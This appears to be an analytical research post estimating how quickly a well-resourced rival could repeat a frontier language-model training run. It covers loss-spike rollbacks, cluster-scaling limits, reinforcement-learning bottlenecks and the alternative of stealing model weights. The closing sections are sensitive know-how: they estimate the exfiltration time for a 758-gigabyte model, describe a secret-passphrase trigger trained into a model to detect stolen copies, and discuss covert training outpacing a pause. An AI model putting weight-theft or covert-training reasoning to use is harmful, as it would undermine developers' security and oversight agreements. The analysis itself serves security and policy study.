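| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 11 | 3,761 | 35% |

The team rolled the 375-billion-parameter flagship back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a loss spike. In the first phase, 184 of the 267 spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded, so a graph of the final model's loss would leave them out. The number of rollbacks and the deepest one in each phase imply that the team discarded between 4% and 36% as many steps as it kept. The true share is probably well below 36%, which would require every rollback to be as deep as the deepest one in its phase.

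The worst stretch came near the end of the first phase. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The team then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, but the run got past the spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000.

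Most of these repeats were automatic. A monitoring program checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if the loss had stayed high for ten steps. The team set no limit on the number of attempts from one checkpoint, because engineers can tell from repeated failures where they need to intervene. At ten minutes per restart, forty attempts take almost seven hours, not counting the training between them. This hardly matters in a run of months, but it would be about a tenth of a run planned to take three days. A faster run would need more frequent checks and engineers who could decide within minutes how far to go back.

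The cause of the spikes is not clear. The 7B and 32B models saw the same text in the same order, yet the 7B had 43 rollbacks and the 32B had 13, so the data alone can't explain the spikes. The K2 Team suspects the learning rate, which it kept at its peak throughout pretraining for every model except the smallest, the 0.9B. That model's learning rate fell steadily, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. In the other runs, a third to more than half of the spikes came after that point. The flagship also had rollbacks much less often in mid-training, which mostly used lower learning rates, with only three in 57,000 steps.

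Spikes are also hard to predict. The gradients grew only in the last ten steps before a spike, and the K2 Team thinks this growth may already be part of the spike. Small differences can determine whether a spike happens. After the rollback to step 196,000, four more attempts from step 199,500 passed the point where five earlier ones had failed. A developer that repeats the recipe from the beginning may therefore see spikes at different steps, and can't rely on knowing where the original run spiked to avoid them.

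### Kimi K2's run without spikes

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Kimi Team trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than the K2 Team used for its flagship, without any loss spikes. The published loss curve is unsmoothed and includes every step except those at the very beginning. A curve might leave out spikes on discarded branches, but the Kimi Team states that the run had none.

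The team had seen a specific danger in advance. It used the Muon optimizer, and in a test model with 9 billion active parameters, the scores that attention gives to pairs of tokens soon exceeded 1,000. Scores of that size usually lead to spikes, and sometimes the loss never recovers. The team therefore added a correction called QK-Clip. In each attention head, one of the parallel units that calculate these scores, let S be the largest score in the current batch. If S is above 100, the method multiplies the scores that the head will produce by

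> γ = 100/S

It does this after the update by shrinking the two sets of weights that produce the scores. In the simplest case, it multiplies each set by √γ. This doesn't change the calculation in the current step, and the weights of heads with normal scores stay the same. In the full run, the largest scores quickly reached 100, stayed there until about 30% of the way through, and then fell to a normal range without further adjustment.

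The two runs differed in optimizer, architecture, data and learning rate, so comparing them cannot show how much of Kimi K2's stability came from QK-Clip. Llama 3 405B used AdamW, like the K2 Team's flagship, and Meta saw few spikes and never had to intervene because of one. Training at this scale therefore does not always require frequent rollbacks. A recipe that has trained smoothly before can save days compared with one that needed dozens of rollbacks, even if both take the same number of steps.

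## How fast a rival with ample hardware could repeat a run

Suppose a rival has the complete recipe for a pretraining run, including the code, the settings and the training data in the right order. It also has a working cluster, with the power and engineers to run it. The rival then needs no research, and only the limits described so far determine how soon it finishes.

Few companies have enough hardware to repeat a frontier run quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost four years on 2,048 H100s at the per-GPU speed Meta achieved, so a developer with a small cluster gains little from the training recipe alone.

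### A run the size of Llama 3 405B

The estimate below is for a repeat of Meta's run on the same type of chip. It combines the number of steps, the time per step and the time lost to interruptions. The cautious version keeps Meta's batch size and assumes each doubling of the cluster slows each chip as much as CoreWeave's last doubling did on the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. The optimistic version uses DeepSeek-V3's batch size and the small slowdown per chip that Meta saw when it doubled its cluster.

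| Assumption | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | The same |
| Speed per chip on 16,384 H100s | 400 trillion FLOP per second | The same |
| Batch size | 16.8 million tokens | 63 million tokens, with no extra data needed |
| Steps | 930,000 | 248,000 |
| Speed per chip on larger clusters | Falls to 76% with each doubling | Constant down to 1,024 tokens per chip per step, then falls to 93% with each doubling |
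| Failures | One per 50,000 chip-hours, each stopping every chip | The same |
| Restart after a failure | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Saving checkpoints and repeating work | 2.5-second saves at the best interval | 0.9% of the time |

The failure rate is Epoch AI's figure for the H100. In both versions, a failure during a restart means the restart has to begin again. Both versions leave out planned maintenance, loss spikes, trial runs and everything after pretraining.

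The last two columns of the results name the limit that takes away most of the benefit of adding further chips.

| Chips | Cautious | Optimistic | Limit, cautious | Limit, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (1×) | 72 days | 68 days | Time per step | Number of chips |
| 32,768 (2×) | 50 days | 34 days | Time per step | Number of chips |
| 65,536 (4×) | 37 days | 17 days | Time per step | Time per step |
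| 163,840 (10×) | 30 days | 8 days | Restarts | Time per step |
| 1,638,400 (100×) | More than two years | 1.7 days | Restarts | Restarts |

Only the first row can be compared with a real run. Meta's GPU-hours imply that run took at least 78 days, so even the cautious estimate is somewhat too short, probably because it leaves out maintenance and the slower training on long sequences.

In the cautious version, a hundredfold increase in chips is counterproductive, because a chip fails every 1.8 minutes and a restart takes ten. The rival would do better to leave most of the chips idle, and its shortest run takes about 30 days on roughly 180,000 chips. The easiest improvement would be faster restarts. Cutting them to one minute shortens the run with a tenfold increase from 30 days to less than 19, without any change to the training recipe.

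The optimistic estimate of 1.7 days is far outside anyone's experience. Each step would last a third of a second and give each chip only 38 tokens. The tenfold row is more plausible, but it also requires a change to Meta's layout, in which one sequence takes more than five seconds to pass through the model. The rival would have to split each sequence among more chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a way to divide the work evenly, which Reflection used for long documents. Later tokens need more work because they draw on all the earlier ones, so each chip takes one piece from near the start of the document and one from near the end.

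### 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips

A cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 useful FLOP per second performs 10^20 FLOP per second, so it completes 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Anthropic gave 10^26 FLOP as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models. Clusters of this size exist. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used …*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called the training of GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

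Suppose the model has 500 billion active parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens. If the usable batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens, DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens scales to about 94 million. The run then takes 355,000 steps of 2.8 seconds each, and each chip processes 940 tokens per step, slightly fewer than in Meta's run. The number of steps therefore doesn't rule out a 12-day run.

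The speed per chip is less certain. Azure's benchmark run of a dense model reached nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second on each GB200. Production runs of mixture-of-experts models have been much slower. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training a model with 35 billion active parameters on 8,192 GB200 chips at about 20% utilization, or 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. Reflection's GB300 chips reached 21% utilization, measured against a slightly lower peak.

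| Useful speed per chip (FLOP per second) | No interruptions | 1-minute restarts | 10-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 11.6 days | 12.0 days | 16.2 days |
| 5 × 10^14 | 23.1 days | 23.9 days | 32.3 days |

These figures use the same failure rate as before, which means one failure every half hour. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would add about a day to the 16.2 days.

### Newer chips and lower precision

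NVIDIA's *AI Training Solutions* claims that Blackwell chips train up to three times as fast as the previous generation. Azure's benchmark step took 1.27 seconds, which was almost five times as fast as Meta's for similar work per chip. The GB200's peak speed in a 16-bit format is about 2.5 times the H100's, so better software and lower precision must account for the remaining factor of two.

If the optimistic batch size works, about 61,000 GB200 chips would each process 1,024 tokens per step. At 1.27 seconds per step, 248,000 steps would take 3.6 days, or 4.5 days with ten-minute restarts. A rival could therefore repeat Meta's 2024 run on 2026 hardware in less than a week, with fewer than four times as many chips as Meta used.

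Part of that speed depends on a number format that recent large runs have not used throughout. The K2 Team and Reflection did most of their training arithmetic in 16 bits, and Microsoft AI used a mixture of 8, 16 and 32 bits. NVIDIA has trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format without instability, but that model is much smaller than Llama 3 405B. A cautious rival would also check a new format before the run, because it alters a tested recipe.

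In principle, more chips can replace better ones. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, calculated that 16 million gaming GPUs from 2012 could complete 10^26 FLOP in three months while staying above 80% of peak utilization. The simulator assumes ideal conditions. If each chip failed as often as an H100, the cluster would have a failure every 11 seconds.

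### Equal but not identical

A rival that only wants a model of the same quality does not need to reproduce every weight, and could hardly do so anyway. Microsoft AI can repeat a run bit for bit, but only with the same hardware layout, model configuration and software version, because computers round sums differently when they add the numbers in a different order. It also accepts slower training to make runs repeatable, for example by turning off a feature that combines data inside the network. The rival can use the faster settings and replace parts of the recipe with better ones.

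Better algorithms help a rival most when the original run is old. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, it falls 36-fold in two years but only 6% in 12 days. Pretraining algorithms alone probably improve more slowly.

An improvement can also arrive all at once. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that methods from 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient. Nesov argues that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP without these methods, a model of the same level would still take 10^26 FLOP with them. On the cluster above, that would cut the uninterrupted training time from 35 days to 12.

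In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), the AI company Magic claims a much larger gain, saying it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute. Magic says the run used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $0.5 million. At the speed of Meta's 2024 cluster, that much computation would take less than seven hours.

The claim concerns text prediction loss, which Magic measured in bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers fairly. Magic tested on text it had kept out of its training data, and the saving varied with the type of text. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the saving was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers, 21-fold on mathematics papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the saving on those solutions was only 15-fold.

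Loss on such text is a reasonable measure of pretraining, but it does not show how well a model would do after reinforcement learning. Magic also weighted its data toward coding and AI research and away from subjects such as local news and sport, so a model with the same loss on code need not match DeepSeek's in general knowledge. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, which a rival with only DeepSeek's recipe would have to find itself.

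### Trial runs and a new cluster

The optimistic estimate assumes that the larger batch works the first time. The K2 Team had also planned batches close to DeepSeek-V3's, but halved them after small tests. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* says that the Muon optimizer supports a larger critical batch size than AdamW, but switching optimizers is an even bigger departure from the recipe. The rival can test these changes side by side on spare chips, but a test long enough to reveal late problems takes time that an exact copy of the run would not need.

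New hardware also requires tuning. Microsoft AI changed its model's architecture and doubled the cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 GPUs between the third and fourth of five major versions. Utilization fell from 22% to about 16%, and engineers brought it back to 20% with faster attention code and other improvements. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (2026), a set of slides by engineers who worked on Trinity Large, reports that one PyTorch upgrade reduced their speed by 10% and describes being first to use a cluster as "not so nice in general".

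At its steady training speed, Reflection could have pretrained Beam in about 13 days on its 6,144 chips, but pretraining took 21.9 days. The team used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. Of the remaining time, it at first spent only 73.2% on training that it kept. Before the last fifth of the steps, the team relaunched the job with all its fixes, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule, and that share rose to 92.3%. A run of a few days could end before engineers found such fixes.

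The job had 103 recoveries, and the median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, almost exactly the cautious assumption. But the job took a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of normal utilization, and in 19 cases it crashed again before returning to full speed. On 100,000 chips with a failure every half hour, a job that recovered this slowly would hardly ever run at full speed. The 12-day estimate therefore holds only if the rival has already solved the problem of slow recovery.

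Microsoft AI's final run lost less time. *MAI-1*, a page of notes on the company's models, quotes 90% productive time and 51 hours of total overhead, and infers from them that pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took 510 hours, or about 21 days. Slow running accounted for 18 of the lost hours, more than the 14 when the job was not running.

### Mid-training and reinforcement learning

A finished pretraining run is not yet a finished product. Mid-training and post-training start from its weights, so they cannot overlap with it.

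| Model | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 21.9 days | 3.9 days | About 28 days of reinforcement learning |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Not stated | Not stated | 13.3 days |
| EngGPT2 | 23 days | 7 days | About 10 days |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | About 21 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trinity Large | 33 days | Not stated | Not stated |

*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller model, pretrained on up to 512 A100 GPUs. Its developers used only an eighth of those GPUs for mid-training, so they could have finished that stage sooner with more. Beam's later stages took longer than its pretraining, even though reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 GPUs and pretraining on 6,144.

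Mid-training is the same kind of work as pretraining, so a larger cluster speeds it up in the same way. *K2-Horizon* lists 57,000 mid-training steps for the flagship, an eighth as many as in pretraining, although longer sequences make most of these steps slower.

Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up because the model has to write answers before it can learn from them. It writes them one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains. Adding chips lets the model write more answers at once but does little to shorten the time each one takes.

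In the simplest arrangement, an update waits until all the answers in its batch are complete, so the longest answer determines how long the step takes. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a run in which answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which writing answers took between 70% and more than 90% of each step. In the survey's own smaller test, it took about half.

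This sets a minimum time that doesn't depend on the number of chips. If a model writes 100 tokens per second and training needs 3,000 updates, waiting for the longest answer in each update alone takes 5.7 days when that answer is 16,384 tokens. It takes 35 days at 100,000 tokens, which long tasks with tools can require. Microsoft AI's reinforcement learning ran for thousands of steps, so 3,000 is realistic.

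Developers can reduce the waiting. *TAILROLL* (2026) presents a scheduler that handles long answers better and shortened each step by 22% in a test with a 14-billion-parameter model. The K2 Team's Uno method speeds up writing by up to 2.2 times without changing the results. Reflection removed most of the waiting by updating the model while slow answers were still in progress, but this meant learning from answers that slightly older versions had written. Even so, about 80% to 84% of Reflection's GPUs were writing answers rather than training.

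Splitting the work by subject also saves time. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models in parallel, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then had to combine them by fine-tuning one model on their answers and finish with another round of reinforcement learning, and these last stages have to run one after the other.

Pretraining for the 10^26 FLOP run takes 12 to 17 days at 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. If mid-training takes two to four days and post-training takes between the K2 Team's 13 days and Reflection's 28, the rival has a finished model four to seven weeks after starting pretraining. If pretraining runs at half that speed per chip, the whole process takes about six to nine weeks. The mid-training and post-training times are the weakest part of this estimate because they come from models with far less pretraining compute.

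### Stealing the weights instead

A thief who takes the finished weights skips all of these stages. The weights of the K2 Team's flagship model take up 758 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer in 17 hours. The thief then needs only enough chips to run the model, so theft is worth far more to a developer with a small cluster than to a rival with ample hardware.

Weights are much harder to use without knowing how the model is built. In a LessWrong discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing …*, one commenter guesses that working out an unfamiliar architecture from the weights alone could take from many person-months to millions of person-years. The commenter also expects that a thief who could reach the weights could probably take part of the code.

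A rival that steals weights also risks detection. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then test any suspicious service for that reaction. It also notes that attackers might get only one chance to steal a model, or many if security is poor. A rival that trains its own copy avoids the passphrase risk, unless the reaction is hidden in the training data, and can train its next model on the same cluster.

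Most of the original developer's effort goes into developing the recipe. Denain and Wu describe the final training run as the last step of a long exploration. A rival that has the recipe can skip that exploration, so stealing the weights as well would save it only the four to seven weeks and the compute needed to repeat the run.

### How much a few weeks matter

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the strongest published support for thinking that such a delay matters. The research note is about developers retraining their own models, not about theft. It considers a period in which AI has taken over AI research and algorithms double in efficiency every month. In its simple models, having to retrain makes this acceleration take about three times as long if training runs initially take 100 days, and about twice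 as long if they initially take 30.

At that pace, if a rival finished four to seven weeks late, the developer's algorithms would by then be 1.9 to 3.1 times as efficient. A rival that stole the weights would avoid this gap, but only for that model. It would have to train the next generation itself unless it could steal each new model too.

At Ho and colleagues' rate of a factor of six a year, efficiency improves by only 15% to 27% over the same delay, and a rival with ample hardware could make up the difference with a somewhat larger cluster. The argument that weeks are negligible depends on this slower rate. backslashN and a commenter, 2001zhaozhao, make a related argument about international agreements. They think Anthropic's low compute figures suggest that unmonitored developers could train dangerous models sooner than people had assumed, which would make covert projects easier and a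 pause shorter. If they are right, keeping the weights secret would do little to delay anyone who had the recipe and enough chips.

The delay also depends on when the recipe leaks. After pretraining, the original developer spends weeks on later training stages and testing, and a rival that gets the recipe in that time can start its own run before the model is released. A rival with a cluster several times as fast could finish pretraining while the original developer was still working on reinforcement learning.
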